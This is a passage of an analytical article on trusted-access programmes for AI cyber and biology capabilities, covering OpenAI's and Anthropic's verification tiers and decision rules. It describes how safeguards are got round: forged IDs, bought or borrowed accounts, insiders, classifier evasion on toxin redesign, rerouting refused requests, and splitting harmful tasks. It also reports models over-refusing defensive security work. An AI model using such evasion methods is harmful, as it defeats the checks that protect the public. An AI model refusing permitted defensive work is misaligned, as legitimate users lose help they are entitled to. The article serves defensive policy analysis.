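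As Biometric Update points out, the ID check connects a person to the account, while the key protects later logins. The key therefore defends well against account takeover, but it shows only that whoever is logging in has it. A verified customer could sell the key along with the account, or log in and pass on other people's requests. OpenAI's rules forbid reselling or proxying Daybreak access, but the key can't prevent either.

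Organisations go through a different process, in which OpenAI may ask about their cybersecurity capabilities and planned work. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That factor concerns the benefit of granting access, and an applicant could rate highly on it without being any more trustworthy.

OpenAI's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs another approval on top of Red. API requests for it must also come from approved internet addresses, so someone who stole an API key would have to send requests through the customer's own network.

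### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. It also ran a Cyber Verification Program with a single level of access to less powerful models. On 6 October it divided that programme into three tiers and added Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives these requirements:

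| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Proof of an established security team or testing firm | Authority to test such systems, and reasons why Red Team Access isn't enough |
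| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The difference between the lower two tiers is large. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

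Someone who passes a two-day check with a false identity would therefore get fairly little help with this kind of attack. The tier where wrongly admitting someone would matter most requires the stronger evidence.

An in-house red team, whose job is to imitate attackers, must show that its employer has a real security programme, for example with a recognised security certificate or the cybersecurity section of an annual report. It must also name its leader and offer evidence of skill, such as testing qualifications or a redacted report. A testing firm can instead cite an industry accreditation or a public record that credits it with finding a software flaw.

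Anthropic prefers evidence that it can look up independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. Customers can misrepresent themselves. One customer who used Claude to draft plans for an anti-torpedo weapon posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic concluded that they were probably working with a Chinese manufacturer.

The checks only partly establish whether a customer has permission to attack a particular system. In-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But this is only the applicant's own promise about future tests, and the published rules don't require proof of permission for every target.

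The security controls exist because a trusted account is more valuable to thieves. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates described earlier used one stolen API key for about three weeks. A key that expired after seven days would have cut that by at least two thirds, unless they could also steal its replacements. Defense Access will ban long-lived API keys from 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends that a customer's software instead prove its identity to get a short-lived credential.

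Approved customers normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The default for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organisations that already have an exemption can keep it for internal work, which leaves Anthropic with less data to review if one of their employees misuses the model. Anthropic plans to replace this arrangement with automated monitoring of data that the customer stores.

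Approval is also easy to withdraw. Anthropic can narrow or end a customer's access at its own discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. This is an advantage over a usage tier that customers reach by paying, because they may feel entitled to what they have bought.

A security firm that serves clients needs a further approval for each service or product. Its staff can use Claude on a client's behalf, or it can build a defensive product whose users never direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet allow products that let outside customers prompt the model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who can receive only a suggested patch has much less opportunity to steer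 it, so the provider needs to know less about them.

### Where payment and time still count

Payment still has a small role in both programmes. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, and Anthropic excludes its Free plan and requires API customers to set up billing. But paying only lets a customer apply, and OpenAI states that a purchase or commercial agreement doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak.

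Time counts in a different way. Neither programme sets a minimum account age. Anthropic looks instead at how long the applicant has existed elsewhere. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar credential must have been registered as a business for at least a year, and an in-house red team can use a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. (A bug bounty rewards outsiders who report security flaws.)

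Of these two, a year of business registration is much weaker evidence. Like an account, a company can sit idle while it ages, and dealers openly sell "shelf companies" to buyers who want an older one. Anthropic also requires firms to have public information about their services, at least two testers with qualifications in offensive security, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. A buyer of a shelf company would have to obtain or fake all of those.

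A year-old bug bounty programme is harder to fake than a year-old account on an AI platform. The company has to invite strangers to attack its systems, deal with their reports and pay them. Those strangers also have their own records, so the evidence doesn't come only from the applicant. The AI account may involve only the customer and the provider's billing system.

Outside records can also show restraint. Someone who reports a serious flaw has often passed up the chance to sell or use it. In Kreps and Wilson's model, this kind of temptation is what makes good behaviour informative.

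One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If so, the affiliate could have shown a reviewer genuine payments for responsible work. Anthropic found that the affiliate treated bounties and extortion as two sources of income from the same targets.

Some professional evidence is also getting easier to produce. Anthropic accepts a single recent credit for a publicly catalogued flaw as proof that a testing firm is established. Project Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July 2026, according to The Hacker News. When AI models find flaws at that rate, one credit is much weaker evidence than it was a few years ago.

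Qualifications have a different drawback, because they prove the holder knows how to attack systems. Few attackers will hold a certificate in their own name, so a certificate is probably decent evidence of honesty. But an attacker who does hold one is likely to do more damage with the same model than one who doesn't.

### Checking biologists

Safe access to biological capabilities depends even more on these checks. After reviewing five cases of worrying research, Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". In two of the cases, researchers redesigned toxins with little interference from Anthropic's classifier, which the company had built to keep novices away from known weapons. The same work could lead to a painkiller or a poison, so a stricter classifier would have blocked both.

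Others have designed similar schemes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security non-profit, published a framework for managed access to biological AI tools in January 2026, and Feldman, Feldman and Anton have proposed a three-tier system.

Anthropic now accepts applications from life scientists through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI requires its own approval for GPT-6 Rosalind. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't carry over to biology, since Anthropic's cyber programme leaves its biology safeguards in place. This is sensible, because experience testing banks' software doesn't show that someone should be working with biological viruses.

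But the people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists. The one who planned bird flu experiments was affiliated with a credible institution and probably had physical access to virus samples. A check that only verified that applicants were real virologists would approve them.

Knowing the institution can also raise suspicion. The chikungunya proposal described work to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. It appeared to come from civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, which was one reason Anthropic investigated further. A check on where the work would take place might have caught this military link, which a check on the applicant's qualifications would have missed.

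Even a sincere scientist may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so they could have passed checks on both their credentials and their honesty.

The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 are a warning about professional checks. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for about two decades at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, where his job was to study anthrax. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the kind of employer, expertise and long work record that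 a professional check looks for.

Companies that make DNA to order have faced the same question longer than AI providers have. Many compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and look into the customer if they find a match. A 2024 US government framework called for both steps.

This system has done poorly in tests. In 2006, a reporter for The Guardian ordered a short, modified piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a flat in London. In a more demanding test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt got the FBI's approval to order disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them.

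The 36 companies may not have examined the customer at all. If a company's software didn't recognise the disguised sequence, the company had no particular reason to ask who was buying it. A customer check that starts only when software flags an order won't happen if the software misses it. An AI provider avoids this weakness if it blocks each user from the capability until that user passes the check, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their specialised models.

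The test also shows that one company's refusal may not stop a buyer who can go elsewhere. Even if 37 of the 38 companies had refused, an attacker might have needed only the last one. AI users can shop around in the same way. The developer of the chikungunya platform set it up to send a competitor's model the biology requests that Claude would refuse.

### Customers that a government approves

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to cut off every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A provider may know which company holds an account without knowing the nationality of each employee who uses it.

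Some early testers of the older Mythos Preview kept their access, including the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). In late June the US government let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access* (2026), and Anthropic did so for a set of US organisations.

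ENISA would do well in almost any check for legitimate defensive work. Its exclusion from a government's list shows that such lists can reflect nationality and foreign policy as well as the risk of misuse, so a provider shouldn't treat absence from one as evidence of bad intent.

Government involvement may be more useful when officials know something the provider can't find out. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. Officials may well know whether a firm has permission to test a power grid, and they may have intelligence about the applicant that isn't in any public register.

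### How people get past the checks

A check can be good evidence and still leave the approved group riskier than ordinary customers, because attackers have a strong reason to apply. The hypothetical provider has a million accounts, 100 of them malicious. Suppose 5,000 honest security workers and 50 of the attackers apply for reduced refusals, and the check passes 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the attackers. The likelihood ratio is 9, three times as high as in the original example. The provider approves 4,500 honest applicants and 5 attackers, so about 1 in 900 approved accounts is malicious, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all accounts.

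OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published how many malicious applicants their checks turn away, so the real ratio could be much better or worse than 9. Known ways of getting past such checks suggest that the ratio varies a lot with the type of attacker.

Forged identity documents are cheap. In 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that a service called OnlyFake sold realistic pictures of fake IDs for $15. 404 Media used one to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. Anthropic tries to prevent this kind of fraud by refusing scans, screenshots and photos of photos. It also refuses digital driving licences, although some carry a cryptographic signature from the issuer that would be much harder to forge than a plastic card. The provider would need to verify that signature, instead of looking at a picture of a screen, to benefit from it.

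Someone can get through an identity check without forging anything by paying a villager to show their own face and passport. The person and the document are both genuine, but someone else then uses the account. Asking for a new live selfie from time to time would make such accounts harder to keep using, because the buyer would have to go back to the same villager each time.

A provider that vets a company also relies on that company to vet its staff. KnowBe4, a well-known American security firm that trains employees to recognise cyberattacks, is the kind of applicant that a trusted-access programme wants. In 2024 it disclosed that it had hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The engineer turned out to be a North Korean operative with a stolen American identity, whose work laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived.

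Other insiders use their real identities but sell their access. TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats* reports that the security company Flashpoint found about 34 posts a day on the dark web related to insider threats in the year to July 2026. Insiders offering access wrote three quarters of them. Flashpoint sells intelligence about such threats, and an offer isn't a completed sale, but the numbers suggest that an attacker who can't pass a check may be able to pay someone who already has.

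Limits on the number of users help because a company that can approve only 25 people has to choose them and can watch them more closely. Anthropic counts every administrator of the customer's API organisation towards the limit for its upper two tiers. A customer that exceeds the limit loses special access in all its workspaces until it complies.

The best-known breach of restricted access to Mythos didn't involve fooling a customer check. A few members of a private online forum reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. According to Fortune (2026), they also guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's practices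 that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training startup.

The group was still using the model two weeks later, when Bloomberg reported the story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks, but that claim comes from an anonymous source. Choosing customers carefully was not enough to prevent this, because Anthropic had also given suppliers access, and the forum members needed only one supplier's worker to get in.

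This was unauthorised access, and there is no confirmed case of an approved customer using Mythos to cause harm. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models in the operations it disrupted up to August 2026, and no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because only a small group of organisations could use Mythos until October. Even if 1 in 900 approved customers were malicious, that group might not have included one. Insiders who use a model for work that resembles their job are also the hardest to detect.

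Verification systems can fail even when nobody attacks them. OpenAI found a technical fault in the process for individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It removed access from those affected, apologised and asked them to apply again under its current rules, without guaranteeing approval. OpenAI hasn't explained the fault, but the request to verify again suggests that some people had gained access without a complete check. If so, the fault could have let in people who should have been refused, and removing access then interrupted the work of legitimate users.

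Honest applicants may also find it hard to get a mistaken refusal corrected. Anthropic lets them apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt at verification, but its support staff can't overturn a refusal or provide details of the checks behind it. Withholding those details makes it harder for forgers to learn what went wrong, but also for genuine researchers whose documents the system has misread.

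## How should a provider decide who gets riskier capabilities?

Stricter checks mean fewer false admissions but more false refusals. How many honest customers a provider should turn away to stop one attacker depends on how much harm the attacker could do and how much the honest customers would gain. Let B be the benefit of serving one legitimate user and L the harm from one false admission. Granting access makes sense when

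odds of misuse < B / L

The odds here are the number of malicious accounts per benign account, the reverse of the odds used earlier. If a group has 1,000 benign accounts for each malicious one, then serving the group gains 1,000 × B and loses L per malicious account.

Suppose the benefit of serving a good customer, B, is $50. If a bad customer can do no worse than leave a $500 bill unpaid, the provider can accept one bad customer for every ten good ones. If a bad customer could do $10 million of damage with a cyberattack, the odds that a customer is bad must be below 5 in a million. Starting from 1 malicious account in 10,000, the provider would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 20. For comparison, restrictions on who could register a domain name had a ratio of about 1.2.

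The base rate also depends on the risk. If one new account in five used a stolen card, the odds of fraud would be 1 to 4, and the provider would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 to bring them down to 1 to 10. A few weeks of undisputed payments could plausibly provide that.

L should be the expected harm that access adds, excluding anything the attacker could have done without it. If access gives someone a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, L is $100 billion. B should include benefits to other people, such as everyone who uses the software that a defender fixes. A provider that used its own revenue as B would give a rich customer's needs more weight than a poor customer's.

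### When a tier is the best option

A provider can also give a capability to everyone or to nobody, so a tier is worth having only if it works better than either option. The table compares the earlier hypothetical provider's usage tier and professional check with both options. It assumes that access is worth an average of $50 to an ordinary honest customer and $20,000 to an honest security professional.

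| Test | Honest accounts admitted | Malicious accounts admitted | Harm per attacker at which the test is the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage tier | 299,970 of 999,900 | 10 of 100 | $389,000 to $1.5 million |
| Same tier after attackers learn the rule | 299,970 of 999,900 | 80 of 100 | None |
| Professional check on applicants | 4,500 of 5,000 | 5 of 50 | $222,000 to $18 million |

The usage tier stops 90 attackers but also shuts out 699,930 honest accounts, at a cost of about $35 million. That is worthwhile only if each attacker would do more than $389,000 of harm. If each would do more than $1.5 million, the provider should refuse everyone, because the ten attackers who still get in would do more harm than the access is worth to the honest accounts that qualify.

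Once attackers learn the rule, the tier is never the best option. It stops only 20 of them, which justifies the false refusals only if each attacker would do at least $1.75 million of harm. At that level, the 80 who get in would do so much harm that refusing everyone is the better choice.

The professional check can justify access to capabilities that could do much more harm, mainly because access is worth more to the people who pass. If access were worth only $50 to them, the upper limit on that harm would be $45,000, because attackers are overrepresented among applicants. A provider should therefore ask what applicants need the capability for, even when their answers are weak evidence of honesty.

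### Why weak signals don't add up

A provider might hope to reach a ratio of 20 by combining several weak signals. Suppose it checks each account's total payments, age, disputed charges, rule violations and steadiness of use. If 80% of benign accounts and 40% of malicious ones pass each test, each test has a ratio of 2. Multiplying the five ratios gives 32.

That calculation assumes that an attacker who passes one test is no more likely than other attackers to pass the next. But a patient attacker with some money can pass all five. Suppose the same 40% of attackers pass every test, while honest customers fail for unrelated reasons, such as opening an account recently or changing jobs. Then only 33% of honest customers pass all five, and the ratio is 0.82. Passing all five tests is now slight evidence of bad intent, even though passing any single test is evidence of good intent.

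To combine the tests correctly, the provider has to measure each one among accounts that passed the earlier ones. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) take this approach to the stages of a cyberattack, multiplying the chance of success at each stage given success at all earlier ones. In the example above, the first test has a ratio of 2. Every attacker who passes it also passes the rest, so each later test has a ratio of 0.8.

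Extra tests help when they stop attackers the other tests miss. An ID check may deter someone who is patient but afraid of the police, and a hardware key may stop a thief who has taken over a verified account. Takeovers also limit what any check on the customer can achieve. If one attacker in 20 uses the account of a genuine customer who passes every such check, at least 5% of attackers pass, so genuine customers can be at most 20 times as likely to pass as attackers.

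### Matching the check to the capability

The decision rule suggests different evidence for different capabilities:

| Capability | Main risk | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More requests to an ordinary model | Unpaid bills, spam | Undisputed payments, account age, no links to banned accounts |
| Help with work that attackers also do, such as confirming a software flaw | Small-scale attacks | Verified identity, protected login, description of the work, monitoring |
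| Writing working exploits | Serious attacks on companies or public services | Proof of the organisation's work, named people who are responsible, permission from the target's owner, stored records |
| Making a dangerous pathogen spread more easily | Mass death | No check is strong enough |

Payment and tenure are useful evidence only for the first capability. For the others, they can at most be conditions for applying.

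*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes linking categories of output to credentials. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification. Wybitul puts the cost of an ID check at under $2 per user. Requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries. That share is low because few people ask about pathogens, but the requirement could affect most of a virologist's queries.

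Wybitul argues that asking for credentials only where the provider would otherwise refuse can help honest users but cannot hurt them. This is right, but it also gives attackers a way in, so the provider still has to check whether the odds among approved users are below B/L.

The provider can also wait to ask for credentials. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests making a model broadly available and checking permission only when someone tries to use a dual-use capability, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful uses. Someone who uses the model only for translation would then never have to show credentials, but an attacker might avoid the check by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Approval can also be limited to one field. In *Palette*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) relaxed a model's refusals in one field while largely preserving them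 elsewhere, but their method relies on the provider to establish who is authorised.

For the most dangerous capabilities, no realistic check is good enough. If L, the loss from one attack, is $100 billion and access is worth $100,000 to each legitimate researcher, the odds of misuse must be below one in a million. Probably fewer than a million people in the world really need help with dangerous pathogens, so the loss from admitting even one attacker would exceed the value of access to all of them.

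Some proposals include limits that apply even to trusted users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would grant access to the most capable systems according to legitimate need and organisational responsibility, with every use traceable to an accountable party. It also sets a "Capability Boundary" above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the access rules. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle biological requests, supports keeping restrictions on especially dangerous biological agents even for verified researchers.

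Having approved users work in a controlled computing environment may be safer than giving them ordinary accounts. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes this for data that could train biological models. Approved researchers would work under continuous monitoring and agreements that limit them to particular projects. An AI provider could offer some capabilities on similar terms, though this would make them slower and less convenient to use.

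### Giving defenders a head start

In cybersecurity, refusing a defender can itself cause harm, because attackers may find a flaw before the defender does. Differential access is a strategy for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, and it has three main options:

- Promote access: spread lower-risk tools widely, with early access or financial help for the defenders who matter most.
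- Manage access: give stronger tools to vetted defenders, with fewer safeguards for those best able to protect their access.
- Deny by default: limit the most dangerous capabilities to a select few.

The right option depends on the defender as well as the model. A company that makes a phone operating system can probably keep its access secure, and each flaw it fixes protects many people. A water utility may be just as important to protect, but lack the staff to use a powerful model safely. It could instead have a trusted operator test its systems with the model, so its own employees never need access. A spend threshold would be a poor way to choose between these defenders because it selects those with the largest budgets.

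Limiting access to a very small group of approved defenders also has drawbacks. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a closed model reduces the risk of misuse but narrows the defensive benefit and makes it depend on one company's private decisions. It contrasts this with OpenAI's cyber programme, which the company said it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

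Anterola and colleagues estimate that putting a model as capable as Mythos Preview on a public API would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. To keep that increase below $1 billion, trusted access would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of the public level. In the professional-check example, 5 of the provider's 100 attackers get access. If all 100 were equally dangerous, exposure would be 5% of the public level, more than three times the target.

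The 1.5% figure rests on Anterola and colleagues' illustrative guesses, and their calculation leaves out any benefit AI gives defenders. They are confident only that public access would exceed the $1 billion mark. They also assume that about 73% of the estimated harm comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and simple malware, which account limits could help reduce. Even if those limits stopped all of it, about $18 billion in harm would remain.

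Defenders may benefit most from getting a model earlier. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release decision as a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. Defenders have to build and test a patch for a flaw, while attackers only need to develop an exploit, so giving both sides the same AI model speeds up attackers more. In 80% to 95% of runs of the game, the company's best choice was to release to defenders first. But language models estimated the game's inputs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would be the right choice in practice.

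*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) shows that restrictions can also favour attackers, if attackers find substitutes faster than the excluded defenders do. Early access is useful only if the chosen defenders put the model to use before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need three months on average, attackers need six, and the public release comes after six months. If both times are exponentially distributed, the defenders would meet both deadlines about 63% of the time.

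### Who loses out

Honest customers differ in how easily they can meet a provider's requirements. A $500 threshold is a trivial expense for a large company but more than a month's pay for someone who earns $400 a month. Other requirements exclude people for reasons that have equally little to do with intent:

| Who | What they may lack | What the provider could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Money, professional record | Sponsorship by a supervisor, free access |
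| Independent researchers | An employer or institution | Published work, past reports of software flaws, a sponsor |
| New firms | Years of registration, client references | The founders' own records, a limited first project |
| Users in poorer countries | Money, certificates that the provider recognises | Fee waivers, local equivalents, manual review |
| People without accepted documents | A passport or licence that the checking company can read | Other documents, an in-person check by a partner |

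There is little evidence on how many legitimate users these requirements exclude. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give researchers AI models or computing power. Five accepted only certain types of institution. In eight or nine, depending on how the reviewing AI model interpreted the terms, the published rules didn't clearly allow winners to use their award without the institution's help. That count includes programmes whose rules were unclear, so it doesn't show that all of these researchers ran into an obstacle.

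Lavinda, a researcher, won a workspace with 25 seats and, following the university's policy, asked its IT department whether supervised students could use it with public data. Eighteen days later, the department had sent only an automated ticket. The AI company could count this as an award even though the planned team project had not been approved.

Researchers in poorer countries may face more obstacles. In *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), Digital Rights Foundation responded to OpenAI's limits on its biology model GPT-Rosalind by asking who defines "legitimate" users and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions. The Oxford white paper *Voice and Access in AI* describes most countries in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia as largely excluded from AI development and governance. Neither source reports how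 many qualified people a provider's checks have turned away.

Customers can't solve the problem by saying in a prompt that their work is authorised. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. Models refused 12.2% of all the requests and 43.8% of those for help with making systems more secure. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. The models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but a provider that checks authorisation separately still has to pass the result to its safeguards.

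Sponsorship can replace a record that an honest newcomer hasn't had time to build. A laboratory could vouch for a student whose work it supervises and agree to take responsibility for any misuse. If the laboratory risked losing its own access, it would have a reason to choose carefully. The provider would still need to limit how many people each sponsor can add, since a dishonest sponsor could sell places.

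Waiving a fee does little to weaken security where payment is a poor indicator of intent. Carter, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, recommends that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who host such tools and follow suitable access procedures. Carter also asks platforms to apply transparent and consistent criteria when judging whether users are legitimate. Free schemes need checks and volume limits too, as the Chinese labs' use of educational accounts for distillation shows. Wybitul suggests manual approval until the required certificates exist.

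Appeals can correct mistakes, but they also attract attackers. In the professional-check example, honest applicants outnumber attackers 100 to 1 at the start, but only about 11 to 1 among those refused. An appeal should therefore require new evidence, not just a second look at the old evidence. If appeals admitted 400 of the 500 refused professionals and 2 of the 45 refused attackers, they would be worthwhile as long as each admitted attacker did less than $4 million of harm.

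### Testing whether a tier works

A provider could replace many of these guesses with data from its own accounts. It should first write down what counts as misuse, including whether failed attempts count. Otherwise, staff might leave out awkward cases after seeing which tier they came from. Spam, card fraud and requests for help with attacks need separate definitions, because a tier may predict one and not another.

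A provider should judge a test by its likelihood ratio, not by how many people it keeps out. A high refusal rate likewise doesn't show that a model judges risk well. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave identical biology prompts to 19 leading models, which refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. The model that best distinguished between levels of risk had only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

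When comparing tiers, a provider should also compare accounts that had similar opportunities to misuse the service. Suppose 10,000 accounts in a low tier send 1,000 requests each, and 20 break a rule once. In a high tier, 1,000 accounts send 100,000 requests each, and 100 break a rule once. The share of accounts that broke a rule is 50 times as high in the high tier, but the rate of violations per request is half as high. Violations per request may be the right measure for spam. For severe misuse, the provider should compare accounts over the same period, with access to the same model, and count the separate people behind each account where it can.

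A provider may find more misuse just because it looked harder, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes about cyberattacks. To reduce this bias, the provider can review random samples of accounts from every tier without telling reviewers which tier each account is in. If 1% of accounts in one tier and 0.5% in another send spam, sampling about 4,700 accounts from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

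Providers need far larger samples to measure rare misuse. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens biological designs from AI agents, refused none of 288 legitimate research plans in a test. Its true refusal rate for such plans could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. When a sample contains no cases, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. To show that fewer than 5 in a million accounts are misused, a provider would therefore have to review about 600,000 accounts and find no misuse. At ten minutes per account, one person would need about 50 working years.

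Providers can get some evidence about severe misuse more cheaply by testing their checks, for example by hiring people to apply with false credentials or use borrowed accounts. But if 30 fake applicants all failed, the true pass rate could still be almost 10%, and real criminals could use methods that hired testers legally can't. Anterola and colleagues list the other figures an audit would need, including how often attackers evade monitoring, take over accounts or get access through someone else.

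A provider should count account takeovers separately from other misuse, because they call for a different response. If most misuse in a high tier came from stolen keys, raising the spend threshold would not help, but issuing shorter-lived keys would.

After publishing a rule, the provider should repeat all its measurements. One sign of gaming would be that many accounts stop paying as soon as they reach the threshold. If those accounts misuse the service more than accounts that passed the threshold through ordinary use, the rule is becoming less useful. For a low-risk feature, the provider could also give access to a small random sample of accounts that fail the rule, to see whether they behave worse than those that pass. It shouldn't do this with dangerous capabilities.

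None of these measurements shows whether honest people can use their access. Lavinda recommends tracking how many awards are used, how soon, and whether the use continues. A provider could also review a random sample of refused applications to look for legitimate users it turned away.

### Putting a price on new accounts

A provider can bring this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer measures how much the safeguards slow misuse by having skilled testers try to get harmful answers and recording how long they take to get around the safeguards.

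The developer measures the effect of bans separately. In the main test, instead of closing testers' accounts, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds to their recorded time. Another team works out how long a banned user would need to get past the identity check and open a new account. The developer combines these times with estimates of how long people are willing to spend on an attack and how likely they are to succeed.

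For example, suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the project would take 20 days without safeguards. Finding ways around refusals adds 50 days. The provider also closes ten accounts, and each takes three days to replace, which adds another 30 days and brings the total to 100. An attacker willing to spend 90 days would give up, but could finish if the provider didn't close accounts, because the project would then take 70 days.

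Buying accounts could largely remove that obstacle. At the prices advertised for Claude accounts in other people's names, ten would cost at most $3,400. Clymer and colleagues assume that their attackers are novices with up to $30,000 to spend. A $1,000 spend threshold on each new account would use $10,000 of that, which is a much stronger deterrent than the same threshold on a single account. A 30-day waiting period adds less deterrence than it seems to, because all ten accounts can age at the same time. Fast bans therefore make a spend threshold expensive, because an attacker whose account is never banned pays it only once.

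The developer in the example keeps testing after release and promises to fix any serious weakness, or restrict access, within a month. That is soon enough in Clymer and colleagues' simulation, where risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level after someone discovers a way around every safeguard, but they acknowledge that their inputs are highly uncertain. The argument also covers only novices who need many answers over weeks or months. An expert who needs only a few answers could finish before the first ban, and the researchers say the argument is hard to make when a small number of requests could cause great harm.
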